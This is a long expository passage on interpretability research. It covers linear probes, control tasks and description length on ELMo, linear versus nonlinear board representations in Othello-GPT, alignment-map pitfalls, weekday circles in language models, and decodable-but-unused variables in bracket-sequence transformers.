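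The test distinguishes between signals that decoding alone would treat alike. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 study in which Grootswagers and colleagues could decode an object's category from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the objects. Someone relying on the decoder's dictum would have concluded that all these areas represent category. The brain may still use the remaining signals for other tasks, and the predictive signals may not cause people's answers.

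Testing for causes requires an intervention. DiCarlo and colleagues review experiments in which damaging or inactivating IT impaired monkeys' ability to distinguish complex objects. The deficits were not always severe, and some experiments found none, perhaps because the animals could solve some tasks another way. These experiments are better evidence that the brain uses IT to recognise objects than any decoder is. But a lesion removes all the information in the tissue, including the position, size and pose that Hong and colleagues decoded alongside category, so it cannot show which information the monkey was using.

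## Grammatical labels in language models: what a successful linear probe shows

Neuroscientists can record only a small part of what a neuron receives, but researchers studying a language model can record every activation, so they can fit a linear probe to the same numbers the model's next layer receives. Many have probed for parts of speech, partly because linguists have already labelled large collections of text by hand. The right label can also depend on context, since "love" is a verb in "they love it" and a noun in "love hurts".

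Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, fitted probes to ELMo, a language model from 2018. ELMo's layer 0 computes 1,024 activations for each word from its spelling alone, and layers 1 and 2 add information from the rest of the sentence. The sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text in which each word has one of 45 grammatical tags. The linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each tag and chooses the tag with the highest sum. After being fitted to layer 1 on 39,832 sentences, it correctly tagged 97.2 percent of the words in other sentences.

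By the neuroscientists' definition, part of speech is therefore explicit in layer 1. But a probe can do well without context. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, found that a probe on layer 0 already tagged 93.7 percent of words correctly. For most words, the usual tag is the right one, and the probe itself may have learned which tag usually goes with each word.

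### Random tags for every word

Hewitt and Liang devised *control tasks* to find out how much a probe can memorise. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely, and assigned it to every occurrence of that word. "The" might be tagged as a plural noun, and "love" as a preposition. ELMo cannot have learned these tags in training, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word from ELMo's activations and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

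The table shows the results for layer 1, all on sentences that Hewitt and Liang did not use to fit the probes. A hidden layer is a layer of units between the activations and the probe's answer.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
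| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units scores only 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags, but 21.6 points higher on the random ones. It has more than a million weights in which to store tags, while the linear probe has about 46,000. Its accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because it could have reached much of that accuracy with any activations that identify the word.

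The probes' mistakes support the same conclusion. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the larger probe often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, although the Treebank labels it singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe combined one signal for plurals with another for proper names. If so, the probe was doing part of the grammatical analysis itself.

### What selectivity mixes together

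A control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. The same linear probe gets 71.2 percent of the random tags right from layer 1 but 65.2 percent from layer 2, because words are harder to identify from layer 2. Hewitt and Liang use this difference to question the usual ranking of the two layers. Layer 1 gives slightly higher accuracy on the real tags (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but layer 2 gives higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), so the probe on layer 1 may be relying more on word identity.

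A probe that works through a prompt to the model got 74.48 percent of the random tags right. This would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) considers whether the model, and not only the probe, can help supply the answer even when the labels are random.

The random tags in a control task also differ from real ones because each word always gets the same tag, as *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out. "Love", for example, can't be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. The best possible model for such a task memorises a tag for each word and guesses the most frequent tag for words it hasn't seen. So a control task tests for only one shortcut, which is the probe memorising each word's tag.

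Suppose a layer has one unit for every word in the vocabulary, active only when that word occurs. A linear probe could assign any tag to each word, so it could decode the word's usual part of speech perfectly, and a random tag just as well. The activations would identify the word, but the grammar would be in the probe's weights, so the probe's success would not show that the layer makes part of speech explicit.

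In the real experiments, accuracy rises from layer 0 to layer 1, which a dictionary of words cannot explain. But a model doesn't need training to supply context. When Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's upper layers with an untrained network, which mixes in information about neighbouring words through random weights, the linear probe still tagged 96.3 percent of words correctly. Training those layers added 0.9 points. The probe itself can evidently learn that the word after "the" is unlikely to be a verb.

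### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 shows how much a linear probe can memorise. It counts the ways of dividing N points in d dimensions into two classes that a flat cut through the origin can separate. The points must be in *general position*, which means that no point in any group of d or fewer is a weighted sum of the others in the group. The number of separable divisions is then

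C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

where (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, credit the geometry behind it to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Every division that a cut could make before still works with the new point on at least one side. The new point can go on either side if some cut that makes the division passes exactly through it, since a tiny tilt then puts the point on whichever side we like. Forcing the cut through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are C(N, d−1) divisions of this kind, and

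C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1)

In two dimensions, a linear cut can make all 4 possible divisions of two points, 6 of the 8 for three, and 8 of the 16 for four. In general, if N is at most d, the bracket in the first formula includes every way of picking from N−1 things, so the total is 2^N and a linear cut can make every division. If N = 2d, the bracket includes exactly half of those ways, so a cut can make half of all divisions.

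Many language models have 4,096 activations per word at each layer. Given 4,096 labelled words in general position, a linear probe can fit any yes-or-no labels perfectly, including labels from coin tosses. With 8,192 words it can fit half of all possible labellings, and the change around that number is abrupt. The fraction equals the chance of getting fewer than 4,096 heads in N−1 tosses of a fair coin, which is about 98 percent for 8,000 words and about 1 percent for 8,400. (The probe's constant b acts as one more dimension, which makes almost no difference here.)

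A linear probe's perfect fit to a few thousand training examples is no evidence that the activations encode the labels. Testing the probe on held-out examples solves this problem, because a probe trained on labels chosen by a separate coin toss for each occurrence of a word will score only about 50 percent on new examples.

Testing on held-out sentences doesn't solve the problem with control tasks, because the new sentences consist mostly of words the probe has already seen. Cover's result suggests why a linear probe does so well on them. If we assume for simplicity that each word always produces nearly the same activations, the probe only has to separate distinct words, not individual occurrences. A probe with 4,096 dimensions could then give arbitrary yes-or-no labels to the 4,096 most common words, which make up most of any English text, and still label them correctly in new sentences.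 Hewitt and Liang fitted their probes to about 950,000 word occurrences, far too many for a probe with 1,024 dimensions to memorise individually, but the number of distinct words is much smaller.

To prevent a probe from relying on memorized labels for individual words, a researcher can hold out whole words. A probe fitted without any examples of "love" or "hurts" can tag them only from features they share with other words. It may still be using a property correlated with the label, such as a typical ending or a position in the sentence. No way of dividing the examples can show that the model contains a mechanism that extracts the label as the probe does.

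### Applying a direction and finding one

Applying a linear probe takes much less work than finding its weights. Scoring a word's activations for one tag takes a single round of parallel arithmetic. Scoring 45 tags takes 45 times as much arithmetic but still only one round, followed by picking the highest score. Finding the weights took many fitting passes over hundreds of thousands of words that linguists had tagged by hand.

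The second kind of work can differ greatly between two layers, or between real and random tags, even when the final accuracies are close. Voita and Titov proposed measuring it with *description length*. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label probability p, sending the label takes −log₂ p bits, which is the log-loss from the formula for usable information. But Bob doesn't have the fitted probe, so the description length must also account for the probe.

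In one method, the *online code*, Alice never sends the probe's weights. She sends the first small block of labels uncompressed. She and Bob then fit identical probes to that block, use them to compress the next block, refit on all the labels sent so far, and continue until Bob has every label. If the labels follow from the activations by a simple rule, the probes predict well after a few examples and the later blocks take few bits to send.

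For example, suppose Alice has 1,000 yes-or-no labels. The first 10 take 10 bits. If a probe fitted to these gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8, the next 90 labels take about 29 bits. If a probe fitted to 100 labels gives it a probability of 0.99, the last 900 take about 13 bits, for a total of 52. If the labels are harder to learn, the probability might still be 0.5 after 10 examples and reach 0.8 only after 100. The total is then 10 + 90 + 290 = 390 bits, although a probe fitted to all 1,000 labels might be equally accurate in both cases.

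Voita and Titov applied the method to Hewitt and Liang's data, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

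On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, since a random tag never depends on context. Yet the random tags take nearly twice as many bits to send, because the probe must learn them word by word. Code length was also more stable than accuracy. When Voita and Titov changed the probe's random starting weights, layers 1 and 2 swapped places in accuracy, but their code lengths remained clearly different.

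The second method, the *variational code*, directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, with more bits for weights that need to be precise. It also removes units that the probe can do without. For layer 1, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones. The two methods ranked the layers in the same order, so the same regularity in the activations seems to let a probe learn from few examples and stay small.

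These figures don't measure linear decodability, because the probe has hidden layers. They also don't isolate how hard it is to find the weights. A long code may mean that the rule is hard to learn or that the activations lack the information, and Voita and Titov have to subtract the final probe's own loss to separate the two. Even after this subtraction, the online code counts labelled examples, not the computing time needed to fit the probe.

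### Which cost belongs to the system

Kirsh does not count practice as part of the work of reading information, and by the same rule he would not count a language model's training as part of the work one of its layers does to read an activation. If a later layer already has the right weights, reading the activation takes one weighted sum. That would still be true if a researcher struggled to find the same weights, just as the owner of a key can read a cipher quickly even if an eavesdropper struggles to break it.

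If no part of the model has the right weights to use a suitable direction, the model is like the eavesdropper, and the direction's existence doesn't help it. During training, the model has to learn the direction from examples. Description length is a reasonable guide to how difficult that is, although the model learns by predicting words and gets no grammatical tags. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, so the model can't learn to use the direction. Applying it would take little computation, but only a modified model could do so.

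A probe's score doesn't distinguish between a model that has the weights and one that lacks them, and neither does usable information.

### The next layer as the reader

The best argument that linear decodability meets Kirsh's criterion is that the next layer of the network could use the same weighted sum as the probe. Most current language models are *transformers*, whose layers contain attention heads and feed-forward units. A feed-forward unit takes a weighted sum of one word's activations, usually after they have been rescaled. An attention head controls how much information moves from one word to another, and it also starts with weighted sums of each word's activations. If a probe can read "noun" from a layer with the weights w, a feed-forward unit in the next layer could do so with the same weights, and an attention head could use them to move information from nouns to a nearby verb.

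The argument also applies to relations between words. Hewitt and Liang also predicted which word each word attaches to, as "old" attaches to "books" in "old books". Their simplest probe scores a pair of words by multiplying their activations together with a table of weights and adding up the results. An attention head scores pairs of words in the same general way, so a transformer could read in one step whatever such a probe can. On ELMo's layer 1, the probe found the right attachment for 89.0 percent of words.

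On this argument, the system's reader C is part of the next layer, the content I is the part of speech, and k is one round of parallel arithmetic. No reader inside the network could be much faster. The argument is stronger than its counterpart in neuroscience because the brain is sparsely wired, whereas in most transformers every unit in the next layer is connected to every activation of the word it processes.

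A successful linear probe shows only that a unit in the network could read the label, not that one does. A layer with 16,384 feed-forward units can compute 16,384 weighted sums, and training adjusts these to improve next-word prediction, so there need not be one for every property a linguist might name. One way to look for a unit that reads the label is to compare the probe's weights with those of each unit. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 1/64, and even the closest of 16,384 random directions would rarely reach 0.08. A unit with a cosine of 0.5 would therefore be a promising candidate. Finding no such unit would be only weak evidence that the network doesn't read the label, since several units can read it jointly.

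There is indirect evidence that language models use the part-of-speech information that linear probes find. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) studied two small language models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, at 19 points during training. They calculated how strongly a tiny change in each activation would affect the model's error in predicting the next word. They then measured what share of this sensitivity lay along the directions used by a linear probe for part of speech, relative to the share expected for random directions, and subtracted the same measure for a probe fitted to random tags.

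In Pythia-1B, the later layers responded to changes along the part-of-speech directions more than word identity alone would explain. This excess peaked early in training, between steps 64 and 1,000 of 143,000, then declined but stayed above zero. The directions may also carry other information, which could be what the later layers respond to. Across the 12 properties in the study, probe scores usually kept rising throughout training even when the sensitivity had fallen, so a better score did not mean that the model's predictions depended more on the property.

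### Why constant time is too coarse a test

Treating the next layer as the reader is a choice that Kirsh's constant-time condition, strictly applied, would not require. The following argument is an inference from how transformers run and does not appear in Kirsh's work or the probing studies.

The constant-time test fails for simple networks with a fixed series of layers, because it counts everything they compute as already explicit in the input. Transformers have the same problem, although they handle texts of very different lengths. Longer texts need more multiplications, because attention compares more words, but these happen in parallel and the number of rounds stays the same. By the constant-time test, whatever the remaining layers can extract would therefore be explicit at every layer, including the model's choice of the next word. (A model that writes out its reasoning can run its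 layers again for each new word, so the number of rounds in a whole answer isn't fixed. Each single pass still has the same problem.)

Counting the remaining steps restores the differences between layers, as it did for the areas of the visual system. Suppose each layer counts as one round, and one weighted sum is enough to read a property after layer 12 but not before. The property is then one round away at layer 12 and about three rounds away at layer 10. The count also has to include width, because a hidden layer with a separate unit for every possible input could look up any answer in two rounds. For 20 yes-or-no features, that layer would need about a million units.

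Measuring such a scale requires probes that do more than take a weighted sum, so memorisation is again a problem. On the attachment task, a probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3 percent, compared with 89.0 for the simpler probe. But the larger probe also scored 93.0 percent on the control task, where a random draw fixes whether each word attaches to itself, to the first word or to the last word. Its selectivity was therefore −0.7, and the extra accuracy on the attachment task may reflect only what the probe itself had learned, rather than information that takes an extra step to extract. After choosing the settings to favour selectivity, Hewitt and Liang still found that a probe with two hidden layers was 1.8 points more accurate than the simplest one. This is better evidence of nonlinear information, though the larger probe was still less selective.

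### Probes in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use control tasks on models newer than ELMo. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) checks its part-of-speech probes by giving each distinct word a random tag. Wang and colleagues go further and define linear decodability as selectivity, so accuracy that a probe could also reach on random labels doesn't count. Researchers also still use description length, for instance in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

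According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, high selectivity indicates that a representation encodes the property. This holds only if the control task imitates the shortcut the probe would take. For grammatical tags the obvious shortcut is word identity, but other properties have different shortcuts.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, uses probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a chain of written reasoning into another run of the model will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Each probe's score is how often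 it ranks a successful state above an unsuccessful one, so guessing would score 0.5. In the two models tested, the probes beat the shuffled control by 0.28 and 0.26 on average, so they were using information beyond position.

Even with the right control, researchers now treat a probe's score as evidence that information is available, and ask for an intervention before they conclude that the model uses it. Hu and colleagues point to earlier work in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied newer models that both interpret and generate images. They could decode spatial information from the pathway for interpreting images, but removing directions there did not selectively impair spatial reasoning. Removing a single direction in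 the pathway for generating images did selectively impair it.

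## The Othello board: how the answer depends on the variable and the reader

A linear probe tests only for the variable in its labels, so it can fail even when a single weighted sum would recover closely related information. Two studies of the same network, trained on the board game Othello, reached opposite conclusions about whether a linear probe can read the board, because they labelled the discs differently.

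### A network trained on lists of moves

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so finding the position from a list of moves requires working through all the captures.

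Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It has 8 layers with 512 activations per move. Its only input is the list of squares played so far, and it was trained only to predict the next one. Nothing in the data describes a board, colours or rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01 percent of cases, compared with 93.29 percent before training. Li and colleagues also trained a version on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was 0.02 percent, so memorised games can't explain the result.

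They then fitted probes that labelled each square black, white or empty. Linear probes mislabelled at least 20.4 percent of squares at every layer, not much better than the 26.7 percent on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer mislabelled as few as 1.7 percent, compared with 25.4 percent on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

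An intervention showed that the network used this information. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as the other colour. They then took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. For altered boards that no legal game could produce, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59.

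### The same discs, labelled "mine" and "yours"

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same network with different labels. It labelled a disc "mine" if the disc belonged to the player to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes were almost perfect. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer.

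| Labels | Probe | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Black, white, empty | One hidden layer | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | not tested | 0.4% |

The intervention also became simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the mover's, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer. This worked about as well as the earlier method, cutting the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc cut the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

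The network seems to have only one linear copy of this information. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports a probe that was 99.4 percent accurate after layer 5. When the researchers removed the probe's directions and fitted a new one, accuracy fell to 33 percent, which is chance for three labels.

### Why colour is harder to read than ownership

A disc's colour depends on whether it belongs to the player about to move and which colour that player has. Suppose m is 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and t is 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m × t is 1 and white when it is −1. This is XOR in another notation, so no weighted sum of m and t gives the right answer in all four cases.

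The turn is easy to read. It normally depends on whether the number of moves so far is odd or even, and Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attended only to every other move. Ownership and turn can therefore both be linearly decodable while colour, which they jointly determine, is not. Colour would be linearly decodable too if the network computed the product m × t for each square, but legal moves can be predicted without it. The rule for legal moves is the same for both players, so it depends on which discs are the mover's, not which are black.

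The linear probes' error rates fit this explanation. About 53 percent of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, and a linear probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones almost perfectly. If it then guessed the colour of each disc at random, it would be wrong on half of the other 47 percent, or 23.5 percent of all squares. The two studies found error rates of 20.4 and 25.0 percent.

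*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) makes a similar comparison with a baseline that uses only which player placed each disc and ignores captures. This baseline correctly labels 80 percent of squares as black, white or empty. The linear colour probe reaches 74 percent, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks anything beyond the list of moves. For "mine" and "yours", the corresponding baseline reaches 81 percent and the linear probe 99 percent. The network must have tracked captures for the probe to do that much better.

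The nonlinear probe succeeds because its hidden layer can compute the missing product. One hidden unit can add m and t and replace a negative total with zero, and a second can do the same with −m and −t. The two results add up to 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. The probe does this last step itself, but its poor score on the untrained network shows that it can't also track the captures.

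Li and colleagues' measurements were correct, but their negative result concerned colour. Changing a disc's colour without changing whose turn it is also changes its owner, so their intervention made the same edit to the board as the later one and worked for the same reason.

### Naming the variable and the reader

The claim that the board is explicit in Othello-GPT is therefore incomplete. A unit in the next layer needs one weighted sum to determine whether a disc belongs to the mover, but two rounds of computation to determine whether it is black. In Kirsh's terms, k is low for both variables but lower for ownership.

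Whether information is explicit depends as much on the reader as on the variable. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes smaller Othello networks. A linear probe recovered the board state about as well from the first layer of a one-layer network as from the first layer of the eight-layer one, but interventions showed that the one-layer network did not use this information to predict moves. A likely reason is that the only step after its single layer is one weighted sum for each possible move, while a move's legality depends on combinations of discs along a line. A four-layer network did use the board information.

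Even in the full network, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, starting from about the middle of the game. They suggest that simpler cues may be enough to predict legal moves when few squares are empty. Editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed the predicted moves, so the network was still using it.

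Whether a representation counts as linear depends on the variable we choose. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects, with a unit whose activation is the square of the distance between them. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared. A researcher could therefore make any network pass the linear test by picking a random direction and defining a variable as the activation along it. "Mine" and "yours" avoid this objection because the rules of Othello define them without reference to the activations. Researchers also used them to predict correctly which moves the network would make after an edit.

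### How powerful the reader may be

A hidden layer was enough to recover colour, but allowing even more powerful readers causes problems, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They study a more demanding test than probing. In this test, a researcher proposes an algorithm and checks whether the network carries it out.

The test needs an *alignment map*, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which represent a variable in the algorithm. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies those coordinates from the second run into the first, converts the result back into activations and lets the network finish. The network passes on that pair of inputs if its output matches the algorithm's output after the same variable is swapped. Researchers usually restrict the map to rotations, so that each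 new coordinate is a weighted sum of activations.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed and that different inputs always produce different activations. It also assumes that every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output, and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers. Roughly, because the activations identify the input, a powerful enough map can work out the input and calculate the algorithm's variable from it. After a swap, the map can supply activations that lead to the required output. Since the map can carry out the algorithm itself, passing the test is no evidence of how the network performs the task.

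The same thing happened in experiments. In one, the task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm had a variable for the order of the names. When the map was nonlinear, language models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly, although they could not do the task.

Two results suggest that the test still has some value. When Sutter and colleagues tested the map on names it had not been fitted to, it mostly failed, so part of its success came from memorisation. Also, an eight-layer map worked almost perfectly at every stage of training, while one- and two-layer maps and rotations came close only later. We would expect this from Kirsh's measure if training makes the order of the names more explicit. However, Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complex the map may be, and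 Kirsh's formula doesn't supply one because it leaves the choice of reader open.

Restricting the map to weighted sums doesn't remove the danger either, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. They imagine a model with a unit that encodes the gender of a sentence's subject but is connected to nothing, and a separate direction that makes the next verb singular or plural. Suppose the two values are (−1, −0.5) for "the man" and (1, −0.5) for "the woman", and the verb is plural when the second value is positive. If a researcher copies the component along the direction midway between these two from "the woman" to "the man", the values for "the man" become (0, 0.5) and the verb changes from "is" to "are". Gender appears to control the verb, although the model never uses the gender unit. The paper reports similar false matches in trained models for grammatical agreement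 and two-digit addition.

The Othello result is less prone to this error because Nanda and colleagues fitted their directions only to predict the board. The search for an alignment map, by contrast, adjusts the map until the outputs are correct.

### Days of the week in a circle

A limit on the reader can also be too strict. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two independent parts, or into two parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could be split this way, but the two coordinates of a circle can't, because each limits the values the other can take.

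A linear probe can read the day of the week even though no single direction represents it. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, a weighted sum of the two coordinates that points towards Monday gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and less for the rest, so a cut-off of 0.8 picks out Monday. Another weighted sum can separate the weekend from the weekdays, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours. But a straight line divides a circle into two unbroken arcs, so no weighted sum of these two coordinates can separate Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday from the other days.

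Sutter and colleagues cite the circles as evidence that models encode some concepts nonlinearly, but Engels and colleagues say the circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a flat, low-dimensional part of the activation space. On that reading, the circles are a reason to let readers use several weighted sums together, but not to allow unrestricted maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small recurrent networks have clearly nonlinear representations, but that nobody had yet shown a pretrained large language model using one as a causal variable.

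Engels and colleagues also intervened on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found that the models use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B, answers such questions by ordinary base-ten addition rather than by moving around the circle. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 and then converts 14 to February. Both findings can be true if the model reads the starting month from the circle and does the addition elsewhere.

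Researchers have also tested whether the points between two days mean anything. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that distances along such curves match distances between the model's outputs, and that steering around the weekday circle changed the outputs smoothly. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that the smoothness depends on the layer. At layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, close to the output, equal steps around the circle had fairly even effects. At layer 2, steps had little effect near each day and a large effect between days, as if the later layers were sorting the activations into seven categories.

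The gaps between days on the circle did not seem to encode the time of day either. Mentioning an early or late hour moved a day's activations at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, about as far as mentioning "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

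Gupta and colleagues caution that the weekday words in the model's vocabulary explain part of the step pattern, and that weekdays are a discrete concept. A continuous concept, such as colour, might have representations all along its curve.

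## Bracket depth: information that can be decoded but is not used

Othello-GPT used the board positions that probes decoded from it, but other networks carry decodable information that seems to make no difference to their output. Strings of brackets are useful for studying such cases because researchers can calculate every variable in the task exactly and know which ones the right answer depends on. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on these strings, decoded three variables from the networks, and tested whether the networks used each one.

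### Depth, distance and the top of the stack

In a balanced string, every opening bracket has a closing bracket of the same type, and the bracket that opened last closes first. After "([{}", the round and square brackets are still open. The square one opened later, so if the next bracket is a closing one, it must be "]".

The *top of the stack* is the most recently opened bracket that is still open, here the square one. The *depth* is the number of brackets still open, here 2. The *distance* between two brackets is the number of steps from one to the other in a tree diagram of the nesting. Since the top of the stack alone determines the type of the next closing bracket, a network could predict the type correctly without recording depth or distance.

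The transformers have two layers with one attention head each, and at most 64 activations per bracket. In the basic version, the strings use 20 types of bracket and nest up to 10 deep. Four harder versions have more types, deeper nesting or both. The main score, *long-distance accuracy*, is the share of closing brackets that a network predicts correctly when the matching opening bracket is at least ten positions back. On the basic version, the networks scored between 98.2 and 100 percent.

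Linear probes on the activations after the second layer identified the top of the stack perfectly. Their estimates of depth correlated at 0.67 with the true depth, but their estimates of distance correlated at only 0.35 with the true distance. The distance probe had a larger squared error than always guessing the average, so distance is only weakly decodable. Depth was easier to decode in the harder versions, where the probe accounted for 71 to 89 percent of its variation.

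The second layer's attention also indicates the top of the stack. When the network has to predict a closing bracket, the head gives about 98 percent of its weight to the matching opening bracket. Spreading the weight evenly over all positions would give that bracket about 1.3 percent.

### Removing directions and masking attention

Sharma and colleagues tested whether the networks used depth by removing the probe's direction from the activations, with the same subtraction as in the heating controller. In the harder versions, long-distance accuracy did not drop.

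They then left the activations alone and prevented the second layer's head from giving any weight to the matching bracket. Long-distance accuracy fell by 0.967, where 1 would be a fall from perfect to zero. Doing the same for a randomly chosen position lowered accuracy by only 0.014.

A third intervention located the step at which the network retrieves the bracket's type. Sharma and colleagues replaced an opening bracket with one of the wrong type, which made the network predict the wrong closing bracket. They then copied activations from a run on the original string into the run on the altered one, one point in the computation at a time. At the position of the prediction, copying activations before the second layer's attention never restored the right answer, and copying them just after it always did. Only the first result is informative, because after this last attention step the prediction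 depends only on the activations at that position, so copying them must restore the right answer.

Describing distance takes more than one direction, so Sharma and colleagues removed increasingly large sets of directions and compared the effect with that of removing random sets of the same size. The table gives the average fall in long-distance accuracy for the basic network with 64 activations.

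| Directions removed | Distance directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

Removing random directions did more damage than removing the same number of the probe's distance directions, at every set size. A random direction overlaps a little with everything the network uses, whereas the distance directions may lie mostly in a subspace that barely affects the output. But removing the distance directions was harmless only for sets of up to eight. The results for 16 and 32 show only that these directions matter less than a typical set of the same size, not that the network can do without them.

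### Evidence that attention reads the same directions

A further result from Sharma and colleagues complicates their conclusion. An attention head multiplies the activations at each position by one matrix to get a *query* and by another to get a *key*. The attention weight that one position gives to another depends on the product of the first position's query and the second's key. Removing 8 probe-aligned dimensions from the queries and keys reduced the attention weight on the matching bracket by 0.78, and removing 32 reduced it by 0.89. Sharma and colleagues conclude that attention probably uses the geometry that the probes found.

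It would make sense for attention to use depth, because the matching bracket is always the latest opening bracket at the current depth. In "([{}", the depths are 1, 2, 3 and 2, so the match is the square bracket. But the experiment doesn't show that this head finds the matching bracket by comparing depths. Sharma and colleagues compare the fall in attention with the weak effects of removing the directions from the activations. A comparison with random directions in the queries and keys would be more informative, since removing random directions from the activations was so damaging.

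The order of the steps may explain why removing the directions from the activations had so little effect, even if attention depends on them. The probes read the activations after the second layer, which is the last. If Sharma and colleagues also removed the directions there, the removal came after attention and could affect only the final weighted sums that determine the next bracket. By that point, the model would no longer need the information about depth or distance, even if it had used it earlier.

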